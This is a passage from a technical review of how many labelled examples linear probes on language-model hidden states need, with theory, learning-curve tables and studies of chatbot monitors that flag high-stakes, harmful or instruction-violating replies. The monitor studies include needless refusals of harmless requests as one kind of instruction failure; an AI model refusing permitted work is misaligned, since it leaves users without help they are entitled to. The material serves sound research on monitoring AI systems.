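where s² is the variance of the noise in the direction of m. The sum of squared variances has taken the place of d, and the same happens in the bound of Cao and colleagues. More examples shrink only the second term under the root. *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure* (2024) finds a similar division in a broader model. With few examples, the total amount of signal relative to noise is the main concern, and with many examples the remaining errors come from signal and noise that share directions.

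For example, a hidden state of width 4,096 with variance 1 in 50 directions and 0.01 in the other 4,046 has an effective dimension of about 162. The table compares this case with one where the variance is equal in all directions. In every row, the class means lie three standard deviations from the midpoint, so the best possible head would be right 99.9% of the time.

| Noise and signal | 10 examples | 100 examples | 1,000 examples |
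|---|---|---|---|
| Equal variance in all directions | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| 50 strong directions, signal in one of them | 99% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| 50 strong directions, signal in a weak one | 52% | 55% | 65% |

In the second row, ten examples are enough for a head with 4,096 weights. In the third row, 1,000 examples are not enough, because the class means are only 0.3 from the midpoint and the errors in w along the strong directions outweigh that difference. A penalty on the weights also makes a difference in a weak direction harder to learn. To give the class means scores of +3 and −3, a head needs a weight of 1 in a strong direction but 10 in a weak one, which makes the squared penalty 100 times as large.

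Cao and colleagues conclude that low-variance directions are easier. They hold the distance |m| fixed, so a less noisy direction separates the classes better. This is consistent with the table, where the distance shrinks along with the noise. A developer could estimate each direction's standard deviation from unlabelled text and divide the direction by it. With 100 examples, this would raise the third row from 55% to 90% but lower the second row from 99.8% to 90%.

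Concentrated variance can make data needs independent of width. Cao and colleagues consider variances that fall off as 1/k^α, where k is a direction's rank. If α is between 0.5 and 1, the separation needed for a small error doesn't depend on width. For α = 0.75, increasing the width from 4,096 to 16,384 only raises the sum of squared variances from 2.58 to 2.60.

A higher effective dimension can sometimes help. If the total variance of the noise is fixed, spreading it over more directions lowers the sum of squares, and the noise in a new text then overlaps less with the noise in the training examples. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, found that an increase in effective dimension drove the differences in few-example accuracy between most layers of artificial vision networks. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*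 (2019) makes the related point that models that fit noisy training data exactly can still predict well, but only if the number of directions with some variance is large compared with the number of examples.

Measurements on language models suggest that the variance is concentrated in relatively few directions, though the exact figures are uncertain. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) collected hidden states for 200 prompts from a Llama model of width 4,096 and a Qwen model of width 2,048. At all three depths tested, the variance fell to near zero after the first 50 to 140 directions. But 200 prompts can't show variation in more than 200 directions. Even if the hidden states varied equally in all 4,096 directions, 200 prompts would give an estimated effective dimension of only about 190. The steep drop before that limit is evidence of concentration,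 but it doesn't show that the remaining directions have no variance. *Intention Collapse* (2026) uses the same measure of effective dimension and compares its trends with two other kinds of estimate because the width far exceeds the sample size.

### Why pretraining may separate the classes

All of this depends on the classes being far enough apart, which the mathematics doesn't guarantee. Experiments on images suggest that the separation comes from training the network. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* describes linear classifiers that learn to distinguish two unfamiliar kinds of object from a few pictures. They are very accurate on the features of a trained network, but poor on raw pixels or the features of a network with random weights.

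In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) observe that many classification tasks can be rephrased as completing a sentence. If a film review is followed by "This movie is", a good language model gives "good" a higher probability after a positive review and "boring" a higher probability after a negative one. A classifier can add up the probabilities of such words using positive and negative weights, so it is a linear classifier on the vector of next-word probabilities.

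Saunshi and colleagues call a task natural if a head of this kind, with no weight larger than B, achieves a small loss τ when it reads the true next-word probabilities. They then prove that the best linear head on a real model's predicted probabilities has a loss of at most

τ + √(2B²ε/γ)

Here ε is the amount by which the model's next-word loss exceeds the lowest possible value. The bound shrinks as ε falls, so better language models should make better backbones. The symbol γ now stands for how well the training corpus covers the task's texts, rather than for a margin, and it equals 1 if the two have the same distribution. But the guarantee is numerically weak. For B = 2, ε = 0.02 and γ = 1, the second term is 0.4. If the task's texts make up only a thousandth of the corpus, the term rises to 12.6, while a head that always answers 50% has a logistic loss of 0.69. Saunshi and colleagues note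 that this is the worst case, in which all of the model's errors fall on the task's texts.

Getting from word probabilities to the hidden state takes two more steps. First, a similar bound provably holds for the average of the model's word vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities, if the task can be solved within the directions those word vectors span. Second, this average is a linear function of the hidden state under an assumption about how the word vectors are distributed. In GPT-2 this linear relationship held only weakly, and the best linear fit left 18% to 39% of the average's squared length unexplained.

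Saunshi and colleagues' experiments support the general idea better than the exact mechanism. On sentiment classification of film-review sentences, a linear head on GPT-2's 768-entry hidden state was 87.5% accurate. A head that used the probabilities of at most 30 relevant words reached 82.6%, and with only one or two words per class it reached 78.7%. A head on the weighted average of word vectors reached 83.3%. The hidden state therefore contains useful information that the theory doesn't account for, as they acknowledge.

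*Why Do Pretrained Language Models Help in Downstream Tasks?* (Wei, Xie and Ma, 2022) uses a hidden Markov model of text to derive the assumption that word probabilities determine the label linearly. In this model, an unseen state changes from one word to the next, and each state produces words with its own probabilities. Wei, Xie and Ma assume that the label depends linearly on the probabilities of the possible starting states given the text.

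For example, suppose a positive state produces "good" 80% of the time and "bad" 20%, while a negative state produces them 30% and 70% of the time. If the language model predicts "good" with probability 0.7, the probability p of the positive state must satisfy 0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.7, so p is 0.8. In general, p is 2 × P(good) − 0.6, which a linear head can compute. This works because the two states have different word probabilities. With more states, it works only if no state's word probabilities are a weighted sum of the others'.

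That condition is strict because it doesn't allow more states than words in the vocabulary, and Wei and colleagues expect realistic models of text to have more. Their theorem also assumes that the language model predicts missing words with exactly the right probabilities, and the head takes those probabilities as input instead of a hidden state.

Both theories show that a good linear head exists, but they don't bound the number of labelled texts needed to find it. They therefore support the assumption that the classes are well separated but don't replace the calculations above.

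An earlier explanation for learning from few examples concerned training the whole network. *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) describes experiments in which training adjusted only a small number of values, and a fixed random rule converted these into changes to all of the model's weights. The paper defines the intrinsic dimension as the smallest number of values that gives 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning. For RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, this was 207 on a task of recognising paraphrases with about 3,700 training examples, and 774 on a task of matching equivalent questions with about 363,000. For the smaller BERT-Base, it was 1,608 and 8,030 on the same two tasks. Longer pretraining reduced the intrinsic dimension, which was also generally lower for larger models.

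These results made it plausible that a model with hundreds of millions of weights could learn from a few thousand examples. They count adjustable values, not directions in which hidden states vary, so they don't measure effective dimension. The 90% criterion is also lenient, since 76.5% accuracy counts as success if full fine-tuning reaches 85%. Aghajanyan and colleagues also bound the gap between training and test error by an unknown constant times √(intrinsic dimension / number of examples). For the paraphrase task, √(207/3,700) is 0.24 even before multiplying by the constant. The bound applies only to models trained in this restricted way.

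### Tasks that still need many examples

When the signal is weak, a head can need more examples than it has parameters. If |m| is 1, even the best possible head is right only 84% of the time. At d = 4,096 with equal variances, the averaging head needs about 9,900 examples to reach 80% accuracy, more than two for every parameter. A signal in a low-variance direction can also require many examples, as the third row of the earlier table shows. It seems plausible that distinctions with little influence on the next word often lie in such directions. The guarantees of Saunshi and colleagues don't cover tasks that can't be solved from word probabilities.

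With arbitrary labels, the two clouds coincide, so |m| is 0 and the formula gives 50% for any number of examples. *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) used vision, audio and language models to study classifiers that assign each input to the class with the nearest average, and found that these classifiers performed near chance when the labels were shuffled.

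More classes require more examples, because each class needs its own average. In the two-cloud example, 100 examples meant about 50 per class. With 28 classes, keeping every pair equally well separated takes about 1,400, and the classifier then has to distinguish the right class from 27 others. In practice, many of those classes are also close together. Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, trained regularised linear probes on seven open models to recognise emotions in Reddit comments. They measured macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class, which counts rare classes as much as common ones. Macro F1 was 0.62 to 0.65 for four broad classes of sentiment but only 0.36 to 0.40 for 28 categories.

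The data set had 36,308 comments, about nine per dimension of the widest hidden state in the study (assuming 4,096 dimensions), but only 39 were labeled "grief" and 51 "pride". A large data set can therefore still have too few examples of some classes. More labels might not close the whole gap, since even people find some of these categories hard to tell apart. For instance, annotators often disagreed about "nervousness", which was close to "fear" in the models' hidden states.

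## How many labelled examples such classifiers have needed in practice

In theory, a linear head of width 4,096 might need ten labelled examples or ten thousand, depending on how far apart the classes are and in which directions they differ. Learning curves show how many it needs on real text. To draw one, a researcher trains the same classifier on larger and larger samples and tests each version on the same texts. The curve rises while extra labels help, then flattens.

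In published results, performance on many tasks barely improves after a few dozen to a few hundred labelled examples, far fewer than the classifier has weights. Other tasks need several times as many. The difference seems to depend on how well the training examples cover the kinds of text in the test set, not on the width of the hidden states.

### Sorting sentences with tens of examples

In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fitted logistic regression with an L2 penalty to the 4,096-dimensional final hidden state of Llama 2 7B. Their 17 tasks had two to four classes each. For each task, they set aside 20% of the data for testing, drew training samples of different sizes from the rest, and repeated the procedure 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy, in percent, for some of the tasks.

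| Task | Classes | 10 examples | 30 | 100 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbait headlines | 2 | 86 | 93 | 97 | 99 |
| Film reviews | 2 | 85 | 89 | 90 | 91 |
| Spam comments | 2 | 69 | 81 | 90 | 93 |
| Emotions in tweets | 4 | 62 | 71 | 76 | 79 |
| Offensive tweets | 2 | 58 | 64 | 67 | 72 |
| Central bank policy | 3 | 46 | 53 | 58 | 63 |
| Mean of all 17 tasks | | 69 | 75 | 80 | 83 |

With two classes, 100 examples is one for every 41 parameters. Average accuracy rises by 11 points between 10 and 100 examples and by 3 more between 100 and 400. Buckmann and Hill also gave GPT-4 the same 17 tasks without examples in late 2023, and it averaged 77%. With more examples, the linear head overtook GPT-4 on 13 of them. GPT-4 is now an old model, but its score shows that most of these tasks were not trivial.

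The spam curve at first roughly follows the two-cloud model's predictions for |m| = 3, which are 67% at 10 examples and 90% at 100. It then levels off at 93%, where the model predicts 98%. Real classes probably overlap more than the model's two clouds do, and some labels may be wrong.

Buckmann and Hill also improved accuracy by wrapping each text in a prompt that named the task, for example by asking whether a tweet was ironic. On the two data sets where they compared different wordings, prompts with little or no instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 20 points for small training sets. The prompt also concentrated the variance of the hidden states. On the median task, the strongest direction carried 23% of the variance with the prompt and 10% without it. These shares cap the effective dimension at about 19 (1/0.23²) and 100 respectively, however the remaining variance is distributed.

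With larger training samples, accuracy often peaked when Buckmann and Hill limited the head to the strongest 30 to 50 directions. On some tasks accuracy fell as they added more directions, and it fell sooner and further if they first rescaled every direction to the same variance. This fits the theory for tasks whose signal lies mostly in strong directions.

A developer may need more labels for testing than for training. If a classifier gets 75% of its test texts right, the 95% confidence interval around that figure is 36 percentage points wide with 25 test texts, 18 points with 100 and 11 points with 250. Buckmann and Hill point out that anyone who checks a large model's answers this carefully already has enough labelled texts to train a linear head.

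### Learning curves for chatbot monitors

Developers also use probes to monitor conversations with chatbots. They often have few labelled conversations of the kind they want to catch, so they ask another language model to write some. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, measured how many such synthetic examples a probe needs for each of three concepts:

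- High-stakes: a lot depends on the outcome of the situation. Issuing a tornado warning counts, and looking up last year's energy consumption doesn't.
- Harmful: the assistant's reply could harm a person.
- Instruction: the assistant's reply does what the user asked.

The tests used 6,462 conversations from 14 distributions (types of test conversation from different sources), with four for high-stakes, four for harmful and six for instruction. Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, which only defined the concept, or a detailed one, which also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. The main backbone was Gemma-3-27B-IT, a Google model of width 5,376. A linear head scored every token's hidden state at layer 32, and a weighted average of these scores gave the conversation's score. Checkervarty trained on 10 to 590 examples, with eight random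 draws for most training-set sizes.

The table shows the AUROC with detailed prompts, averaged over the four models that wrote the data.

| Concept | 10 examples | 30 | 80 | 350 | 590 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Harmful | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Instruction | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.84 |

Checkervarty defines the saturation point as the smallest training size after which no further doubling of the data adds more than 0.01 to the AUROC. It was 110 to 170 examples for high-stakes and 110 to 350 for harmful, depending on which model generated the data. For instruction, it was 350 with data from two of the models, while with data from the other two the AUROC was still rising at 590. A training set of 110 examples has one example for every 49 parameters of the head.

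Saturation points are imprecise, because random variation between draws can shift one by a whole step in the list of sizes. Checkervarty therefore also fitted a smooth curve to the results:

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

A(n) is the AUROC after n examples, L is the level at which the curve starts, U is the level it approaches and k is its steepness. At n = m, the fraction equals half of U − L, so m is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. The median m was 22 for both high-stakes and harmful, and 164 for instruction.

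A finished classifier needs more than half of the improvement. If k is 1, reaching 90% takes nine times the half-gain size, or about 200 examples for the first two concepts and 1,500 for instruction. Single values of m are unreliable, since the 95% interval spanned more than a factor of ten on a third of the curves that rose. The medians are more reliable, and the gap between 22 and 164 is large.

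These counts leave out the labels used to decide when to stop each training run. For that, Checkervarty used a separate set of 290 to 1,908 labelled real conversations, which a developer with only 80 labelled examples wouldn't have. In a further experiment, Checkervarty trained on real conversations and used synthetic ones to decide when to stop. Instruction again improved most slowly as examples were added. With 80 real examples, its AUROC was 0.18 below its value with the largest sample, compared with 0.06 for high-stakes and 0.02 for harmful.

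### Width and data needs compared

Checkervarty repeated the experiments on three smaller backbones, always at a middle layer. If the number of examples had to grow in proportion to width, Gemma-3-27B would need 2.6 times as many as the narrowest of the three. The widths in the table come from the models' published configurations.

| Backbone | Width | Saturation point, harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
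| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | above 590 | hardly learnable |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | above 590 | still rising after 350 |
| Mistral-NeMo-12B | 5,120 | 170 | still rising after 350 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 5,376 | 110 to 350 | 350 to above 590 |

The probe for the harmful concept needed more examples on the two narrower models than on the two wider ones. For high-stakes conversations, 110 examples brought the probe's AUROC within 0.04 of its 590-example value on all four models. On the three smaller models, ten of the 18 learning curves that Checkervarty averaged over writers were still rising at 590 examples, against two of 12 comparable curves on Gemma.

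Across 383 fitted curves, differences between the test distributions accounted for 42% to 45% of the variance in the logarithm of the half-gain size m, and most of that came from the concept. The choice of backbone accounted for 1% to 2%, the model that wrote the data for 3% to 5%, and the level of detail in the prompt for almost none. About half of the variance was unexplained, including 22% from random differences between draws.

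The small share for the backbone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the widths differ by less than a factor of three while the half-gain sizes differ by factors of ten or more. Even if half-gain size were strictly proportional to width, width would explain only about 5% of the variance, by a rough calculation from the reported medians. The direction of the differences in the table is more informative, because it is the opposite of what the third premise predicts.

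Buckmann and Hill also compared backbones, using 100 training examples per task. They included two models built specifically to turn sentences into vectors, bge-large-en-v1.5 and OpenAI's ada-002.

| Backbone | Width | Mean accuracy on 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 1,024 | 73% |
| ada-002 | 1,536 | 75% |
| Stable LM Zephyr 3B | 2,560 | 79% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4,096 | 80% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5,120 | 79% |

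Width does not appear to have been the main obstacle. The bge model did worst, even though its head had only a quarter as many weights to fit as the one on Llama 2 7B. Both sentence-vector models lagged most when training samples were small. Among the three generative models, doubling the width made almost no difference.

Neither comparison isolates the effect of width, because the narrower models are also smaller or serve a different purpose. A better backbone may separate the classes more clearly, which could hide a need for more labels caused by the extra dimensions. But developers who move to a larger model also change width and other properties together, and in these experiments the wider backbones did not need more labels overall.

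### How many kinds of conversation the examples cover

The large difference between concepts is still unexplained. Earlier studies suggested that variety matters more than quantity. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes on more than 40 data sets to find a single flat boundary between a model's correct and incorrect outputs. According to Checkervarty, probes trained on 10 examples from each data set (400 in total for 40 data sets) were as accurate as probes trained on 800 from each (32,000 in total), while adding data sets kept improving the results.

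McKenzie and colleagues trained probes on hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They tried several ways of combining the tokens into one score, including a softmax-weighted average and the highest of a series of moving averages. Checkervarty reports that even for this one concept, the number of examples at which the probes stopped improving depended on the design of the probe and on the mix of synthetic examples and examples from the test distribution.

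Checkervarty directly tested the effect of variety in the training examples. Each test distribution represents one kind of conversation, and each training example was meant to imitate one of those kinds. For each kind, Checkervarty trained probes on examples of that kind only, on the mixed set, and on the mixed set without that kind, then tested them all on that kind. The table gives the medians for synthetic examples.

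| Concept | Half-gain size, one kind only | Half-gain size, mixed set | Improvement kept without that kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes | 7 | 8 | 95% |
| Harmful | 7 | 18 | 90% |
| Instruction | 11 | 117 | 67% |

Within a single kind, a probe learns instruction almost as fast as the other concepts. With real conversations, the half-gain sizes for a single kind were 12, 9 and 17. Instruction differs from the other concepts mainly in how much training on one kind helps the probe with the others. A probe that can recognise high stakes in a medical report can also recognise them in a doctor's conversation with a patient. The instruction kinds include refusing a harmless request, contradicting a document the user supplied, and answering an earlier question again. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals was close to chance on all the other instruction kinds. It had probably learned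 to spot refusals, which doesn't help when a reply is cooperative but wrong.

Checkervarty estimates that this lack of transfer accounts for 79% of the gap in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale) between instruction and the other two concepts with synthetic examples, and 66% with real ones. The instruction set also contained six kinds instead of four, but that alone can't explain a sevenfold difference.

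A developer can use this to estimate a labelling budget. Let R be the half-gain size for the mixed set divided by the half-gain size for one kind alone. Let T be the AUROC of a probe that is trained on one kind and tested on the others, and let K be the number of kinds (not of classes). Checkervarty proposes

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R ranges from 1, when T is 1 and every kind fully substitutes for the others, to K, when T is 0.5 and nothing transfers. For real instruction examples, K was 6 and T was 0.59, so the rule gives R = 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1. Multiplying this by the half-gain size for one kind, 17 examples, predicts a half-gain size of 87 for the mixed set. The measured R was 4.7, and the measured half-gain size for the mixed set was 75.

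The rule is less accurate for individual kinds. Its predictions were within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of the 14 kinds with real examples, but for only 8 of 13 with synthetic examples. In the worst synthetic case, it predicted 3.1 when the measured value was 32. The rule is accurate enough to choose between dozens and hundreds of examples, but not to plan an exact number.

Small-sample theory ties data needs largely to class separation. It assumes that training and test texts come from the same distribution, so it has no counterpart to R. Checkervarty tested whether 118 measures could predict the half-gain size of each test distribution. The Fisher ratio, which compares the distance between the classes with the spread within them, had a rank correlation of only −0.18 with half-gain size. Needless refusals were the easiest distribution to learn from its own examples, but had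 the third-largest half-gain size with synthetic ones. Fourteen distributions are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that developers should worry about mismatched training data before class separation.

This evidence comes from one author, three concepts and one type of linear head. Other concepts could need a number of labelled examples anywhere between those for high-stakes and instruction, or more than either.

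### A task with arbitrary names

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) provides a contrasting case using Gemma-4-31B, whose hidden states have 5,376 entries, the same number as Gemma-3-27B's. Each prompt described a small invented world of randomly named states connected by rules, and the model had to choose action A or B to reach the larger reward. In one experiment, a probe had to identify which of twelve candidate states the chosen action led to.

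The test worlds used new names, so memorising names did not help. The probe had to learn to match the hidden state just before the model's answer with the hidden state where the right name appeared in the prompt. Its accuracy was 39% after training on about 218 worlds, 62% after 421 and 75% after 852, compared with 8% for guessing. Accuracy was still rising steeply at that point. When trained on 700 groups of related worlds from a larger data set, the probe reached 89% accuracy on new groups.

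Other information was much easier to extract from the same model's hidden states. In a related experiment, a linear probe predicted which action the model was about to choose with 97% to 100% accuracy at the better layers, and the difference between the rewards with about 93% accuracy. Whether a few examples are enough therefore depends on what the classifier has to predict, even when the model and the width of its hidden states stay the same.

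However, the matching probe multiplied two vectors together through a pair of trained matrices, so it wasn't a linear head. The smallest version in Sion's first experiment had 86,016 weights, sixteen times as many as a linear head with one score. Some of the probe's need for data may come from this design. The first experiment, which used fixed vectors for the names instead of hidden states from the prompt, also shows that such a probe can overfit badly. After training on 2,625 worlds, probes for several intermediate states were 80% to 93% accurate on those worlds but only 24% to 31% accurate on new ones, where chance was 17%.

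### Surface cues and text-only baselines

A learning curve that flattens at a high level can still be misleading. If an accidental feature correlates with the labels in both the training and test texts, a probe can do well by detecting that feature, and adding more data of the same sort will not reveal the problem.

In *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026) trained probes to judge how well someone has mastered a foreign language. They had 6,049 learner essays in seven languages from nine collections, rated on the European scale from A1 (beginner) to C2. They trained five types of probe, three linear and two nonlinear, on seven backbone models with widths from 768 to 4,096. They measured agreement with the official ratings using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement,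 and penalises large errors more than small ones.

The average score was 0.587 when training and test essays came from the same nine collections, but 0.379 when the test essays came from a collection that the probe had not seen in training. Too little data can't be the main reason for the drop, since every probe trained on more than 4,600 essays, which is more than one for each entry of even the widest hidden state. The width of the hidden state made no consistent difference. In three models of the same family, with widths of 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096, the average score on new collections fell slightly, from 0.384 to 0.372 and 0.352, but the average at each probe's best layer rose from 0.427 to 0.452 and 0.453.

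A probe could guess ratings in these collections without measuring proficiency. In the Italian collection, 775 of 806 essays were rated A2 or B1, so a probe could make a good guess just by recognising Italian. In one of the English collections, all the learners had answered the same essay question, and 487 of 488 essays were rated B1 or above. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had picked up language, topic and other properties of the collections instead of a general measure of proficiency. Their experiment doesn't show how much each property contributed.

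A text-only baseline helps to detect such shortcuts. A developer trains and tests this classifier on the same examples as the probe, but it uses simple features of the text, such as word counts, instead of hidden states. If it does about as well as the probe, the probe's score is no evidence that the hidden states contribute anything beyond those features. Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan used a baseline with three features: essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

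| Test essays from | Probes, average | Three text features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same collections | 0.587 | 0.446 | 0.141 |
| a new collection | 0.379 | 0.336 | 0.043 |

On new collections, the probes lost most of their advantage over the baseline, and some linear probes did worse than it. For example, linear regression on the model of width 2,560 averaged 0.323 across layers. A developer who compared scores only within the same collections would have overestimated how much the hidden states add, so the baseline is most useful together with a test on data from a new source.

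Sion used a similar baseline for a harder task, naming a state on the path that the model had not chosen. The baseline received seven features of the prompt plus the model's choice of A or B, so it wasn't strictly text-only. It was right about both worlds in 19.5% of the test pairs, compared with 2.0% for the main probe, which is about the rate expected from guessing. The target was therefore partly predictable from simple cues that the probe did not pick up.

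Developers can also remove some shortcuts when they build the data. For three of the four harmful test sets, Checkervarty paired each user message with one harmful and one harmless reply, so a probe that responds only to the topic of the message scores at chance. Filtering the finished data was less useful. When Checkervarty removed the synthetic examples that a word-count classifier could most easily sort, the average AUROC changed by only 0.0001, well within the margin of error.

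### Who wrote the training text

A monitor usually reads replies that its own backbone wrote, but its training examples often come from other models or from people. Kirch, Dower and colleagues studied this mismatch in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation* (2026), where "off-policy" means text that the monitored model did not produce. According to Checkervarty's summary, how the training text was generated mattered much more for some behaviours than for others, and it mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. Checkervarty's own experiments can't show how well such probes work on the backbone's own replies, because other models wrote the training conversations and the test conversations came mostly from existing data sets.

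The source of the examples can matter a lot. For the instruction concept, 590 synthetic examples from the general prompt gave an average AUROC of 0.71, while the same number from the detailed prompt gave 0.84. Only 300 real examples from the same sources as the test conversations gave 0.97. For the harmful concept, however, the general and detailed prompts both gave 0.89. Adding more examples of the wrong kind can even lower the AUROC. When Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the instruction examples from the general prompt, the AUROC fell from 0.78 with 80 examples to 0.71 with 590.

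## Classifiers that train fewer or more parameters than a linear head

If the parameter count determined how many labels a classifier needs, developers could use fewer labels by training fewer parameters, and they would need more labels for every parameter they added. Developers have tried training both fewer and more parameters than a linear head has. The table lists the main designs, with typical parameter counts for two classes.

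| Design | What it reads | Numbers it takes from the labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| Label words | one hidden state | none |
| *CHAIR* | the model's score for an answer at every layer | 7 |
| Sparse-feature probe | about 1,000 selected features | about 1,000 |
| Linear head | one hidden state of width 4,096 | 4,097 |
| Class centroids | one hidden state of width 4,096 | 8,192 |
| Scoring gate | all tokens at all layers | about 100,000 |
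| Self-attention aggregator | all tokens at all layers | 18 to 283 million |
| Low-rank fine-tuning | the text, through a modified backbone | about 42 million |

The two-cloud model shows what a developer gains and loses with a compact design. Suppose |m| is 3 for a hidden state of width 4,096, and the developer replaces this hidden state with six summary features, each with noise of variance 1. The summary loses some of the separation, so |m| might drop to 2 or 1.

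| Examples | Full hidden state, \|m\| = 3 | Six features, \|m\| = 2 | Six features, \|m\| = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 97% | 79% |
| 100 | 90% | 98% | 83% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 98% | 84% |

The better summary beats the full hidden state up to about 360 training examples, and the worse one only up to about 50. Training a classifier on six features takes very little data, but adding more data can't recover the information those features leave out.

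### Scoring label words

A language model's output layer has one row of weights for each token in its vocabulary. A developer can classify a film review by adding "It was" and a blank after it, then comparing the model's scores for "great" and "terrible" in the blank. This comparison is a linear head whose weight vector is the row for "great" minus the row for "terrible", so its weights come entirely from pretraining.

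Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, justified this design with the argument from parameter count. A new two-class head on RoBERTa-large, whose width is 1,024, has 2 × 1,024 = 2,048 weights (they used no offsets), and they considered it challenging to learn so many from, say, 32 examples. They then fine-tuned the whole model on 16 examples per class, once with a new head and once with label words. These are their accuracies for film reviews:

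| Output | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "great" for positive, "terrible" for negative | 92.7% |
| "cat" for positive, "dog" for negative | 91.5% |
| "dog" for positive, "cat" for negative | 86.2% |
| "terrible" for positive, "great" for negative | 83.2% |
| New head, no added words | 81.4% |

Label words clearly helped, but the parameter count is a poor explanation for the gain. None of the four label-word versions adds parameters, yet their accuracy varies by 9.5 points, depending on how well the pretrained weights suit the task before training. Both methods also train the roughly 355 million existing weights of RoBERTa-large, so the new head's 2,048 parameters hardly change the total. On a harder task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, label words reached 77.2% and a new head 48.4%. Moving the blank to the end and removing the punctuation around it cut the label-word result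 to 65.8%.

When developers fine-tune the whole model, a prompt that states the task has often helped as much as hundreds of labelled examples. Classifying by label words works less well when the backbone is frozen, because the weights can't adapt to the task. In *Token-based Decision Criteria Are Suboptimal in In-context Learning*, Cho, Sakai and colleagues (2025) plotted the hidden states of 2,048 restaurant-review prompts and found that the boundary between the words "positive" and "negative" separated the two classes badly. Existing corrections, which shift this boundary or rotate it slightly, didn't solve the problem.

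### Class centroids

Cho and colleagues instead averaged the last hidden states of each class and assigned a new text to the class with the nearest average, or centroid. For two classes with centroids c₁ and c₂, comparing squared distances gives a linear head:

w = 2(c₁ − c₂), b = |c₂|² − |c₁|²

For example, if c₁ is (2, 0) and c₂ is (0, 1), then w is (4, −2) and b is −3. A hidden state of (1, 1) scores 4 − 2 − 3 = −1, so the classifier assigns it to the second class. Its squared distances from c₁ and c₂ are 2 and 1, so comparing distances gives the same answer.

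A centroid classifier stores more numbers than a linear head, but training can't adjust them separately because each is an average. It can still memorise its training examples. With 32 examples, equal variances and a width of 4,096, it would fit random labels perfectly, because each example moves its own class's centroid towards itself. If centroids do well on few examples, an inability to overfit can't be the reason.

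Cho and colleagues compared centroids with six other methods on ten data sets and six models, giving each method 16 training examples per class. Centroids were best throughout, with a macro F1 about 20% higher than the strongest alternative. On OPT-2.7B, an older Meta model, they were ahead with just one example per class and kept improving up to 128, while the label-word methods gained nothing from additional data. Centroids of the model's output probabilities did worse than centroids of its hidden states, which suggests that the output probabilities lack some useful information that the hidden states contain. However, none of the six alternatives was a trained linear head.

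In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) tested linear heads, a centroid method, attention-based probes and sparse-feature probes. They asked what to do when examples of one class are scarce, as with rare misbehaviour by a chatbot, but examples of the other are plentiful. For spam detection on Gemma-2-9B, they trained on 1 to 150 spam emails and either an equal number of legitimate emails or 1,750 of them. For the five best probes, using 1,750 legitimate emails instead of an equal number raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 with one to ten spam emails, but gave no average improvement with 50 to 150.

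Such a gain is limited because the noise variance in the difference between two centroids is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples in the two classes. With five of each, this sum is 0.4. With five spam emails and 1,750 legitimate ones, it is 0.2, the same as with ten of each. So if a centroid classifier starts with equal numbers of both classes, adding unlimited examples of one helps at most as much as doubling both. With 50 spam emails, there is already little noise left to remove.

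Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o mini write additional spam emails. Doubling the spam set with these emails helped the best probes about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 made the centroid classifiers much worse, while the sparse-feature probes continued to improve. A centroid classifier weights every example equally, so repetitive synthetic emails can shift its average. The spam task was easy by design, because it used only emails that the backbone could classify correctly when prompted.

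### CHAIR and its seven parameters

*CHAIR* ranks candidate answers to a question by how likely they are to be true. Applying the model's output layer to the hidden states of every layer gives each answer a score at every layer, and *CHAIR* relies on the fact that the scores of true and false answers can rise at different rates. For one question put to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores of true answers rose by 6 to 8 per layer near the final layer, while those of false answers rose by 2 to 4.

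The algorithm has five steps:

1. Append a candidate answer to the question and run the frozen model once.
2. At each layer, apply the output layer to the hidden states and add up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. A model with 32 layers gives 33 scores, including one for its input vectors.
3. Over a chosen range of layers, compute the mean, maximum, minimum, standard deviation and slope of the scores. Add the model's actual output score as a sixth feature.
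4. Subtract each feature from the largest of the six and divide by the difference between the largest and the smallest.
5. Fit a logistic regression with a weight penalty to answers labelled true or false. For a new question, choose the answer with the highest predicted probability of being true.

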